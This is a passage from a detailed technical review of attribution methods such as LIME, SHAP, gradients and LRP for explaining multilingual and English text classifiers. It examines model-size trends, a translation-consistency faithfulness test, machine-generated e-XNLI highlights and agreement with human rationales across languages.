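LIME's agreement of 0.9445 is surprisingly high for a strict measure. If annotators ranked five words per review, any imperfect ranking would score at most 0.8, so LIME would have to match their exact order on at least 72% of the reviews to reach 0.9445. LIME scored far lower on the ERASER film reviews, even though that benchmark uses a looser measure. Mersha and colleagues used 100 texts from each dataset and three annotators, all machine learning experts. They don't report how many words the annotators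 ranked or how closely they agreed with one another.

LIME could agree closely with people and still not be faithful to the model. In a faithfulness test on IMDB reviews with BERT-base, *ICE* reports a significance rate of 57.4% for plain gradients and 33.2% for attention, but 0% for LIME and integrated gradients. On SST-2, which consists of shorter film-review sentences, LIME was the only method above 0%, at 11.4%.

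### Trends across the five models

Agreement with people changes in opposite directions for different methods. These are the scores for film reviews.

| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.877 | 0.698 | 0.890 | 0.945 | 0.969 |
| SHAP | 0.414 | 0.435 | 0.501 | 0.563 | 0.663 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.218 | 0.299 | 0.372 |
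| LRP | 0.643 | 0.274 | 0.208 | 0.201 | 0.198 |
| Attention | 0.166 | 0.146 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.065 |

The trends are the same on the tweets. LIME's score doesn't rise steadily with model size, since it is lowest on BERT-base, the second-smallest model, on both datasets. Not all the other measures improve with model size. On film reviews, robustness is worse on DeBERTa than on TinyBERT for all five methods; for SHAP, it worsens from 0.036 to 0.214. Contrastivity falls for every method except LRP.

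These models differ in more than size. TinyBERT was trained to imitate a larger BERT, and XLM-R and DeBERTa each have their own training text and vocabulary. XLM-R large and BERT-large are about the same size apart from their subword tables, so size probably does not explain LIME's improvement from 0.890 to 0.945 between them. The training text or the vocabulary could explain it. It could also be chance, since the sample is small and the paper gives no margins of error.

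BERT-base and BERT-large give the cleanest comparison of model sizes in the study. On both datasets, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients agree more with people on BERT-large than on BERT-base, while LRP and attention agree less. This fits the wider trend, but the result comes from only one pair of models.

Some independent evidence supports the decline in LRP and attention. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) applied LRP and attention rollout, which accumulates attention over the layers, to 16 English encoders. They compared the resulting explanations with human rationales for two sentiment datasets and a set of commonsense questions. Agreement fell as model size increased in five of the six combinations of dataset and method, and the fall was significant in four. The exception was LRP on the commonsense questions, where agreement rose significantly.

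However, the agreement was very low, with token F1 for LRP averaging 0.29 over the 16 models. Annotators had marked about 30% of the words in each text and each method selected a similar share, so choosing words at random would give an F1 of about 0.30. The LRP explanations therefore matched people's choices about as well as random words would, and a trend among such scores is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

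Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also tested four distilled models, which are small networks trained to imitate larger ones. The models averaged 0.31, mostly because of DistilRoBERTa's 0.36, and one was below the overall average.

### Four sizes of DeBERTaV3

Heyen and colleagues avoided mixing model families by using four sizes of DeBERTaV3, with 22, 44, 86 and 304 million parameters. These counts appear to leave out the subword embedding tables, because the 86-million model has the same number of layers and vector length as XLM-R base. The larger models don't always have more layers, since the 22-million model has 12 and the 44-million model has six.

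The study used LIME to explain model predictions on 100 texts from each of three datasets. MNLI and e-SNLI are inference datasets like XNLI, while CoS-E contains commonsense questions with five possible answers. e-SNLI and CoS-E also include words highlighted by annotators. The models were not trained on CoS-E and treated each possible answer as an inference problem.

The faithfulness score is comprehensiveness averaged over rationales containing 10, 30 and 50% of the text. The paper's printed formula gives a sum, but its prose describes an average. The plausibility score is the number of words chosen by both LIME and the annotators, divided by the number chosen by either. Higher is better for both measures.

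| Dataset | Measure | 22M | 44M | 86M | 304M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.823 |
| MNLI | Accuracy | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.778 |
| e-SNLI | Human overlap | 0.282 | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| e-SNLI | Accuracy | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| CoS-E | Comprehensiveness | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.391 |
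| CoS-E | Human overlap | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| CoS-E | Accuracy | 0.331 | 0.336 | 0.359 | 0.378 |

Comprehensiveness is highest on the largest model in all three datasets, but only the rise on CoS-E is clearly larger than the sampling error. From the smallest to the largest model, comprehensiveness rises by about three standard errors on CoS-E, 1.6 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MNLI. These figures treat the samples as independent, and a paired comparison on the same 100 texts might be more sensitive.

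The CoS-E rise may not mean better explanations either. The drop in probability can't exceed the model's original probability, so a more confident model can get a higher score for an equally good explanation. Heyen and colleagues also don't compare their scores with scores for random deletions. Zhao and Aletras do, and they found slightly lower comprehensiveness on BERT-large than on BERT-base, using other attribution methods.

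Overlap with human highlights stays flat on CoS-E and falls slightly on e-SNLI as model size increases. It remains above the overlap expected from random choices of the same average length, which is roughly 0.15 on CoS-E and 0.10 on e-SNLI. The CoS-E comparison is also flawed because LIME explains the answer the model chose, which was wrong more than 60% of the time, while the human highlights justify the correct answer.

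Heyen and colleagues infer that LIME may not reflect how the models work, because the models improve while the overlap stays flat. This assumes that a more accurate model relies more on the words people would choose. It could instead be better at using cues that people ignore, and then a faithful explanation wouldn't move closer to theirs. On e-SNLI, accuracy also rose by only 1.2 percentage points, so there was little improvement for the explanations to reflect.

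Explanations can change with model size even when their average quality stays flat. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) compares the top words that LIME and SHAP selected on three sizes of Llama 2, a generative model fine-tuned here for classification. The lists generally had little overlap, and the paper reports the same for BERT. A bank that checked a large model's explanations would therefore have to check them again after switching to a smaller one. Size may not be the cause, however, because two models of the same size can also rely on different words, and LIME can give different answers on a single model.

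### Comprehensiveness on neutral sentence pairs

Heyen and colleagues doubt whether comprehensiveness works for inference because of neutral pairs, in which the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. One such pair in MNLI is "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants" and "Bars and restaurants are interesting places". If the test deletes "interesting", the pair is still neutral, so the model may correctly keep its prediction. The explanation then gets a low score even if "interesting" was the word that mattered. In a contradictory pair, by contrast, deleting the conflicting word usually removes the contradiction.

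Their results partly support this.

| Dataset | Label | 22M | 44M | 86M | 304M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Contradiction | 0.810 | 0.853 | 0.895 | 0.939 |
| MNLI | Entailment | 0.759 | 0.805 | 0.768 | 0.750 |
| MNLI | Neutral | 0.788 | 0.794 | 0.728 | 0.789 |
| e-SNLI | Contradiction | 0.805 | 0.744 | 0.808 | 0.759 |
| e-SNLI | Entailment | 0.713 | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| e-SNLI | Neutral | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.701 | 0.768 |

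Neutral pairs score lower than contradictions in seven of the eight comparisons. But a score of 0.65 or more means deletion usually changed the neutral prediction, so the problem affects only some pairs. Each score comes from just 32 to 36 texts.

The size trend also depends on the label. On MNLI, the whole increase from the smallest to the largest model comes from contradictions. On e-SNLI, scores worsen for contradictions and improve for the other two labels. If larger models had more faithful explanations, the improvement should not depend on the label. XNLI has the same three labels, so the same doubt applies to the comprehensiveness scores that Zhao and Aletras report for it in Spanish, French and Hindi.

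### Size within one multilingual family

Apart from Zhao and Aletras's comparison of XLM-R base with large, nobody seems to have measured attribution quality across several sizes of one multilingual encoder. The nearest recent work is on other kinds of model. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tested eleven image classifiers with five explanation methods. Most comparisons between sizes showed no significant difference. When the difference was significant, the largest model did best only 12% of the time.

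Studies of generative models more often find that larger models give more faithful explanations, but they test explanations that a model writes about its own answer, not attribution scores. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, found more faithful self-explanations from larger models in a sample of 75 models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) associates each doubling in model size with an 11.9 percentage point gain in faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found steady gains with size in the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among proprietary models.

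Besides XLM-R, EuroBERT would suit such a study because its models range from 210 million to 2.1 billion parameters. Marone and colleagues found that the small and base versions of mmBERT are close in accuracy, averaging 75.8% and 77.7% on XNLI in ten languages. Their similar accuracy would make it easier to separate the effect of size from that of accuracy.

Running time is one obstacle. Heyen and colleagues needed 35 minutes to run LIME on 100 CoS-E questions with their smallest model and over four and a half hours with their largest. XLM-R XXL has 35 times as many parameters as that largest model. Larger models can also be harder to fine-tune. *Worth Their Weights?* (2026), a study of discourse parsing, used XLM-R base because training sometimes failed with the large version.

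A multilingual study would also have to account for accuracy improving more in some languages than in others. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) fine-tuned five sizes of BLOOM, a multilingual generative model, on English. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy on XNLI rose from 80.7% to 88.6% in English but only from 41.2% to 44.0% in Turkish, where guessing would give 33%. If explanations improved with size in English and not in Turkish, the unequal gains in accuracy alone might be the reason. Explaining only sentences that every size classifies correctly would reduce this problem but leave few Turkish sentences to explain.

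## Attributions for the same sentence in two languages

Zaman and Belinkov test attribution methods by checking whether matching words get similar attributions in a sentence and its translation. This test separates methods much more sharply than deletion does, with scores from 0.00 to 0.72. But much of the difference between methods comes from whether they keep the sign of their attributions, and one method that does not use the model's prediction gets 0.70.

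### The procedure

The test relies on a rule from Jacovi and Goldberg, who collected the assumptions behind earlier work on faithfulness. By this rule, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. They noted that the rule is hard to apply to text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Translation offers a way round this, since it changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. The test has six steps:

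1. Fine-tune mBERT and XLM-R base on MNLI, which is in English, three times each with different random seeds.
2. Take the English examples in XNLI and their Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. Both models do well in these four languages.
3. Score every word in both versions with the same attribution method.
4. Match the words of the two versions with awesome-align, a word-alignment program.
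5. Give each English word the sum of its matches' scores.
6. Calculate the Spearman (rank) correlation between the English scores and these sums, then average over examples and languages.

In symbols, if $A(k)$ is the set of foreign words that match English word $k$, and $\omega_j$ is the score of foreign word $j$, the sum in step 5 is

$$\bar\omega_k = \sum_{j \in A(k)} \omega_j$$

Zaman and Belinkov illustrate this with "8pm", which matches both "20" and "Uhr" in German. The table uses their example, but the sentence around it, "The train leaves at 8pm" ("Der Zug fährt um 20 Uhr ab"), and the scores are invented.

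| English word | Score | German matches | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | Der (0.04) | 0.04 |
| train | 0.20 | Zug (0.25) | 0.25 |
| leaves | 0.15 | fährt (0.08), ab (0.03) | 0.11 |
| at | 0.10 | um (0.12) | 0.12 |
| 8pm | 0.50 | 20 (0.20), Uhr (0.18) | 0.38 |

Both columns rank "8pm" first and "train" second, but "leaves" and "at" change places. With $n$ words and $d_k$ the difference between the two ranks of word $k$, the correlation is

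$$1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.90$$

Without the sum, "20" alone would rank below "Zug", and the two languages would seem to disagree about the most important word.

The result depends on good word alignments. For one mBERT model, the correlations fell to almost zero when the researchers replaced the alignments with random ones.

### Scores for each method

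Saliency is the absolute value of the gradient, not multiplied by the embedding. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but ignores negative signals at certain units. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a padding token and records how the output changes. Layer activation reads off the numbers in a word's embedding.

The table gives the main results for explanations of the model's top prediction. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are for English XNLI, averaged over both models. Higher is better for every metric except sufficiency, where lower is better.

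| Method | Keeps sign | Translation test | mBERT only | XLM-R only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient, L2 | No | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Layer activation, L2 | No | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | No | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Saliency, L2 | No | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Layer activation, mean | Yes | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
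| SHAP (Shapley sampling) | Yes | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | Yes | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Input-times-gradient, mean | Yes | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| LIME | Yes | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The standard deviation across methods is 0.25 for the translation test, but only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that deletion tests can't properly distinguish between methods, because noise from unnatural inputs obscures the real differences. They also think deletion unfairly favours methods like occlusion, which alter the input themselves.

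Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, demonstrated such favouritism on film reviews with BERT. They compared an attribution method that deletes words, one that considers likely alternatives to them, and one that uses padding tokens. Each method came first when the test altered the text in the corresponding way. When the test deleted words, for example, the deletion method scored 0.541, against 0.477 and 0.466 for the other two.

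This weakens deletion tests, but a wide spread in scores between methods does not by itself make the translation test better, because a test can separate methods by something other than faithfulness.

The best method is the same on mBERT and XLM-R, but much of the remaining ranking changes. Saliency ranks above integrated gradients on mBERT but below it on XLM-R, and SHAP's score drops from 0.37 to 0.08. The average score across all 13 variants tested is 0.42 on mBERT and 0.34 on XLM-R.

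### Signs and aggregation

The choice of aggregation greatly affects the results of gradient methods. Input-times-gradient scores 0.72 with the L2 norm and 0.06 with the mean. The L2 norm, unlike the mean, discards the sign. If "not" strongly supports "contradiction" in English while "nicht" opposes it just as strongly in German, their L2 scores still match.

Guided backpropagation shows the effect of sign most clearly. It modifies the gradient only at ReLU units, which mBERT and XLM-R don't use, so here it gives the ordinary gradient, and its L2 scores are identical to saliency's. But averaging the raw gradients gives a faithfulness score of 0.00, while averaging their absolute values, as saliency with mean aggregation does, gives a fairly high 0.57.

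The low score for raw gradients is expected, because their mean shows how the output would change if every number in a word's embedding rose by the same amount, which has no obvious significance. For integrated gradients, the mean is the natural choice because it preserves completeness up to a constant factor. Using the L2 norm instead raises the translation score of integrated gradients from 0.19 to 0.61 but loses completeness. On XLM-R, integrated gradients with the mean has the highest comprehensiveness of all 13 variants (0.35) for the top prediction, though its lead is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs.

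Zaman and Belinkov report that gradient methods are usually more faithful than methods that alter the input. The comparison is uneven because LIME, SHAP and occlusion keep the sign of their scores, while the gradient methods that beat them by a wide margin don't. Among methods that keep the sign, SHAP is second only to layer activation. Taking absolute values of the LIME, SHAP and occlusion scores would make the comparison fairer, but the study doesn't do this.

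Random error may also lower LIME's score. The researchers ran it with 50 altered copies per example, the default in their software, while a Spanish XNLI example has 28 words on average. Fitting up to 28 coefficients to 50 data points gives unstable results, so two runs over the same English sentence might produce different attributions. Measuring that difference would show how much of LIME's low score comes from translation.

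### Which output to explain

The researchers also computed every explanation using the loss for the correct label instead of the score of the predicted class. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct label less probability. Most L2 scores hardly change (input-times-gradient stays at 0.72), although integrated gradients with the L2 norm falls from 0.61 to 0.56. Most methods that keep the sign score higher with the loss. SHAP rises from 0.23 to 0.27, occlusion from 0.15 to 0.20, integrated gradients with the mean from 0.19 to 0.24, and LIME from 0.04 to 0.07.

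These gains probably arise because the model sometimes predicts different labels for a sentence and its translation. If it labels an English example "entailment" and the German version "neutral", explanations of the top prediction concern two different labels, and a word that supports one may oppose the other. Explanations of the loss avoid this problem because they always concern the same label.

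Different predictions for an example and its translation must be fairly common. XLM-R gets 84.4% of the English examples right and 76.5% of the German ones, so its predictions differ on at least 7.9% of them. For mBERT, predictions in English and Swahili differ on at least 30%. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule applies only when both inputs and outputs are similar, but Zaman and Belinkov don't mention removing examples with different predictions.

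The loss depends on the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using in tests of faithfulness because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. An alternative that doesn't use the labels would be to keep only the examples for which the model makes the same prediction in both languages.

### Layer activation

Layer activation scores 0.70, just behind the best-scoring method, even though it explains nothing about the prediction. Its attributions come from the embedding layer, before the model has compared any words, so they are the same for every class, and replacing the rest of the network with random numbers wouldn't change them. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats sensitivity to a model's parameters as a necessary condition for faithfulness, along with similar explanations for similar inputs. Layer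 activation fails the first condition for every layer above the embeddings.

Scoring each token by the length of its embedding gives similar results in both languages because the inputs are similar. Names, numbers and punctuation marks often look the same in both languages, so they use the same rows of the subword table and get the same score. Embeddings may also be systematically longer or shorter for common words than for rare ones, in which case "the" and "der" would have similar scores for reasons unrelated to the task.

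This also casts doubt on the top-scoring method, input-times-gradient, whose lead over saliency may come from the embedding rather than from a better account of the prediction. The method multiplies the embedding, which scores 0.70 on its own, by the gradient, which scores 0.57. The gap between the two is wider on XLM-R, where the embedding scores 0.69, the gradient 0.51 and their product 0.73.

Deletion tests don't reliably show that layer activation is a poor method either. It has the worst sufficiency in the table with the L2 norm, as it should, but with the mean it has the best sufficiency of any method on mBERT when the others explain the top prediction (0.20, against 0.25 for the next best).

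The translation test would be better if it used layer activation as a baseline, the way deletion tests use a random ranking. It could also use a partial correlation, which measures how much two sets of scores agree after removing the agreement that embedding length alone would produce.

### Thai, Swahili and Urdu

Zaman and Belinkov repeated the test in the three languages where their models did worst. The table shows accuracy, the average score over all methods, and the scores of two methods with the L2 norm. All figures are averages over mBERT and XLM-R.

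| Language | Accuracy | All methods | Input-times-gradient | Layer activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| French | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Bulgarian | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Thai | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Urdu | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Swahili | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Over the seven languages, accuracy and the average translation score have a correlation of 0.83 (p = 0.02). At least part of the drop in scores where the model is weaker must come from the inputs or the word matches, rather than from less faithful explanations. Layer activation doesn't use the model's prediction, so it can't become less faithful to it, yet its score falls by about as much as that of input-times-gradient and has a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy.

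Poor alignment probably affects Thai most. Thai is written without spaces between words, which makes it harder to split into words and align, and random alignments reduce the scores to almost zero. Among the three weaker languages, Thai has the highest accuracy but by far the lowest translation score, contrary to the overall trend.

XLM-R is more accurate than mBERT in all 15 XNLI languages but has a lower average translation score, so the link with accuracy doesn't hold between models either. The low Urdu figure isn't a reliable measure of how far a developer can trust explanations in Urdu.

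### Whether the model uses the same words in both languages

The test is valid only if the model reaches its prediction in the same way in both languages. If it doesn't, a faithful method should give different scores, and the test would wrongly mark it down. Ju and colleagues raise this objection against all tests that compare explanations of similar inputs. They point out that agreement on one of two or three labels is weak evidence of how a model reached it, since even random reasoning would agree half the time on a yes-or-no question.

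Ju and colleagues supported this with a model whose reasoning is partly visible. One part selects a fixed share of the words (20% for film reviews), and another predicts the label from those words alone. They then replaced some words with synonyms, searching for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, the old and new selections had an average overlap (F1) of only 0.32. In 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version whose selection had no word in common with the original. With 20% replaced, this rose to 50.5%.

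These are worst cases found by a deliberate search, whereas translators don't try to confuse the model. They show that a model can rely on different words even when the meaning and label stay the same, but they don't show how often this happens in translation.

The way XNLI was translated could cause XLM-R to behave differently across languages. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, point out that professional translators translated the two sentences of each example separately. If "car" appears in both English sentences, the Spanish versions might have "coche" in one and "automóvil" in the other. Inference models tend to predict entailment when two sentences share many words, and translating the sentences separately weakens this cue.

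XLM-R large, fine-tuned on English, labels 32.4% of the English examples as entailment but only 27.0% of the translated ones, although the true share is one third in every language. When it is fine-tuned instead on English text that was translated into Finnish and back, it labels 33.1% of the translated examples as entailment. This suggests that the gap comes more from how translation changes the text than from a failure to process the other languages. If the model fine-tuned on the original English relies on a repeated word in English and on something else in Spanish, its explanations for the two versions should differ.

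*Do Multi-Lingual Pre-trained Language Models Reveal Consistent Token Attributions in Different Languages?* (2021) makes almost the same comparison but interprets a mismatch in the opposite way, as evidence that the model has failed to transfer what it learned about which words matter. Like Zaman and Belinkov, it finds that consistency correlates strongly with task performance. A low correlation between the attributions in two languages can't by itself show whether the model or the method is responsible.

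Comparing several methods on the same model and sentences helps a little, because any real change in the model's reasoning between languages is the same for all of them. But a method that is insensitive to that change, as layer activation might be, will score higher for consistency than one that reflects it.

Zaman and Belinkov offer some evidence that translations are similar inputs for their models. They took the models' final vectors for groups of eight XNLI examples and compared them with the vectors for the translations of the same eight and for ten random groups. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which is high when the examples in one group resemble each other in the same pattern as the examples in the other. The translated group had the highest similarity more often in multilingual models than in single-language models.

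This test is easy to pass, because a translation only has to be more similar to the original than unrelated sentences are. It also compares whole examples, and two sentences can have similar final vectors even if different words produced them. Oddly, in one control result, a Turkish BERT matched translations better than an English BERT fine-tuned for inference, and the researchers don't explain why. Some matches may come from shared names, numbers or sentence lengths alone.

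Ju and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by training models to resist small changes in wording and by leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both methods would suit the translation test, as would using examples whose two sentences were translated together, which would preserve more of the repeated words.

### Later use of the test

Few later studies seem to have adopted the test. Zhao and Aletras describe it in their five-language comparison but use deletion instead. They could not have used it to compare XLM-R with a French RoBERTa, because the test requires a single model that processes both languages. In their 2023 paper on soft measures, they had already repeated Ju and colleagues' warning against assuming that similar inputs should have similar explanations.

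*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) also uses translated examples and deletion tests, but on generative models. Its experiment keeps the input fixed and changes only the language of the model's explanation, so it does not depend on the model processing two translations the same way.

### Machine-made highlights in 15 languages

Zaman and Belinkov found no human highlights for inference outside English, so they created e-XNLI, a version of XNLI with highlights in all 15 languages. They made the highlights by machine in four steps:

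1. Compare attribution methods with human highlights on e-SNLI, using English BERT models, and choose one of the best. This was saliency with the L2 norm, computed from the loss.
2. Apply it to the English part of XNLI with a fine-tuned mBERT.
3. Highlight every word that scores above 0.167, the threshold that agreed best with people on e-SNLI.
4. Copy the highlights to the other 14 languages with awesome-align.

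The choice in step 1 was close. Saliency had a mean average precision of 0.655 and input-times-gradient 0.653, both with the L2 norm and the loss. Mean average precision is high when a method ranks the words people marked near the top. The gap of 0.002 is weak support for the paper's claim that the most plausible and the most faithful methods are different. Layer activation supports that claim better, since with the L2 norm it came second in the translation test but reached only 0.437 here, behind SHAP and occlusion.

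As one check on e-XNLI, the researchers ran saliency on each language and compared the results with the copied highlights. Spanish scored 0.77, Arabic 0.66 and Chinese 0.54. The researchers present these scores as plausibility, but the only human judgement in the XNLI highlights was the choice of method and threshold. English scores a perfect 1.0 because the same method produced its highlights, and the other scores mostly measure consistency with English.

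Thai scores 0.93, far above every other language except English, even though it has the lowest translation score. If the software treats long stretches of Thai as single words, nearly all of those words may contain a highlight, and any ranking would then score well. But Chinese, which also has no spaces between words, scores lowest, so the cause must depend on how the software divides each language.

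To check the machine's highlights, annotators corrected them on 30 examples in each of four languages, ten per label. The table compares the original highlights with the corrected ones.

| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| English | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Arabic | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The agreement is good, but the annotators were the two authors and a colleague, and they edited existing highlights instead of marking clean text. People who edit suggestions tend to keep more of them than they would have marked themselves. The annotators also skipped examples the model got wrong. The Russian result shows how uncertain the figures are. The Russian highlights are copied from the English ones, so English mistakes should carry over, yet precision is 14 points higher in Russian. Differences in annotators' standards,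 or chance in a sample of 30, could explain this.

Using e-XNLI to rank attribution methods would be circular. Suppose saliency wrongly highlights "restaurant" in an English example, and the alignment copies the mistake to the Spanish version. A better method that ignores "restaurante" would lose points, and saliency would probably gain them. Other gradient methods might also benefit because their scores resemble saliency's. Zaman and Belinkov advise caution, particularly about using this data to train models to explain themselves. Highlights marked directly by people, which exist for Danish and Italian, don't have this problem.

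## Agreement with human highlights and reading times in several languages

In a corpus of film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, explanations of multilingual encoders agree with human highlights about equally well in all three languages. Eye-tracking studies find larger differences between languages, but word length alone can match reading times as well as a model does. Both comparisons test whether explanations are plausible to people, so they don't show whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

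### A corpus of highlights in three languages

In *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) took 250 English sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews. They machine-translated the sentences into Danish and Italian and corrected the translations by hand, changing about one in six. Two annotators per language then marked the passages that supported the correct label (positive or negative) and ranked up to five words by importance. These highlights, like others in Hindi and Telugu, come directly from people, whereas those in e-XNLI were generated by machine.

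The two annotators for each language agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 in English, 0.71 in Danish and 0.64 in Italian. The paper describes them as native speakers, but there were only four annotators for the three languages, so some must have worked in two. Nine other people guessed the sentiment of 28 examples and were right 82% of the time with the highlights and 70% without.

The researchers fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R base on English, Danish, Italian or all three, with three training runs each, and tested every model in every language. They explained the predictions with LIME and SHAP.

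### Rank-biased overlap

Annotators ranked about three words per sentence, while LIME and SHAP can rank all 17 or so. Ordinary rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's require both lists to contain the same items. Cutting the longer list to three words doesn't help, because they may not be the words the annotator chose. These correlations also give a swap at the bottom of a list the same weight as one at the top, although the first few words matter most in an explanation.

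Jørgensen and colleagues therefore use rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed for lists that are incomplete or share only some items. It works like a person who reads down both lists together. At each depth $d$ the person notes the agreement $A_d$, which is the number of items that both lists have in their top $d$, divided by $d$. The person then continues with probability $p$ or stops. As Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write it, the score is

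$$\text{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Jørgensen and colleagues set $p$ to 0.68, which puts 86% of the weight on the first three ranks.

In one of their examples, "A warm, funny, engaging film", the annotator ranks "funny" first, "engaging" second and "warm" third. Suppose a method's top three are "engaging", "funny" and "film". The agreement is 0 at depth one, 1 at depth two and 2/3 at depth three. The extrapolated version of the measure keeps agreement at 2/3 for the missing ranks, which gives a score of 0.53. Swapping the method's first two words would raise the score to 0.85.

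Jørgensen and colleagues say that the extrapolated version handles tied ranks, but Corsi and Urbano show that the original paper does not make clear how to calculate it with ties. This could affect LIME, which can tie several words at a score of zero.

For the highlighted passages, the study uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one. Random scoring gives 50%.

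### Accuracy and agreement on XLM-R

The table shows XLM-R's results in percent. Agreement here is the average of four scores: AUC and rank-biased overlap, each for LIME and for SHAP.

| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Italian | Accuracy, Danish | Agreement, English | Agreement, Italian | Agreement, Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.4 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
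| Italian | 84.2 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 62.0 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| Danish | 84.8 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 60.7 | 59.7 | 61.2 |
| All three | 85.8 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.5 |

XLM-R is most accurate in English whatever language it was trained on, but when the training data is in a single language, its explanations agree with people most in that language. For example, the model trained on Italian is 1.6 percentage points more accurate in English than in Italian, but its agreement is 0.8 points lower in English.

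Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the accuracy advantage in English comes with greater reliance on spurious cues. The evidence for this is weak because the differences in agreement are under one point, and the English sentences are originals while the others are translations. Machine translation can make the sentiment ambiguous, as in "Questo film fa impazzire", which the researchers corrected because Italians sometimes use the phrase as praise. Similar errors in the Danish and Italian test data could explain part of the accuracy gap.

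Training on all three languages has a larger effect, lowering all 24 agreement scores (two models, three languages, two methods and two measures) by an average of 3.9 points compared with training only on the test language. Average accuracy is 82.1% in both cases. Agreement is not always lower than with zero-shot transfer. In Danish, mBERT's agreement is 55.1 after training on all three languages, slightly above the 54.0 and 53.7 after training on English or Italian alone.

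The drop may come from longer training rather than from the number of languages. The combined training set contains each review three times, once per language, so these models train for longer with the same number of passes through the data. Training a model on three copies of the English data would separate the two explanations.

### How large the differences between languages are

Agreement averages 59.50 in English, 59.27 in Italian and 57.54 in Danish across both models and all training settings. The difference between English and Italian is negligible, with Italian scoring higher on highlighted passages and English on rankings.

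Danish is about two points behind English, mostly because of mBERT, where the gap is 3.1 points, compared with 0.8 on XLM-R. The paper concludes that multilingual models "are not equally right for the right reasons across languages", but for XLM-R the difference is very small.

Even the two-point gap may be due to chance. The standard deviation between training runs reaches 2.1 points for SHAP's AUC. The paper reports a deviation of 0.0 for all the other agreement scores, which is implausible for three separately trained models, especially with a method as random as LIME. The deviations may be on a scale from 0 to 1 while the scores are percentages.

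Agreement is moderate in every language. AUC averages 67% and rank-biased overlap 0.50, compared with roughly 0.15 for a random ranking of a 17-word sentence. In another test, the researchers used LIME's scores for XLM-R to predict whether annotators had highlighted each word. The predictions were correct for 73.0% of words in English, 72.8% in Danish and 75.4% in Italian. Predicting that no word is highlighted would be correct about 68% of the time.

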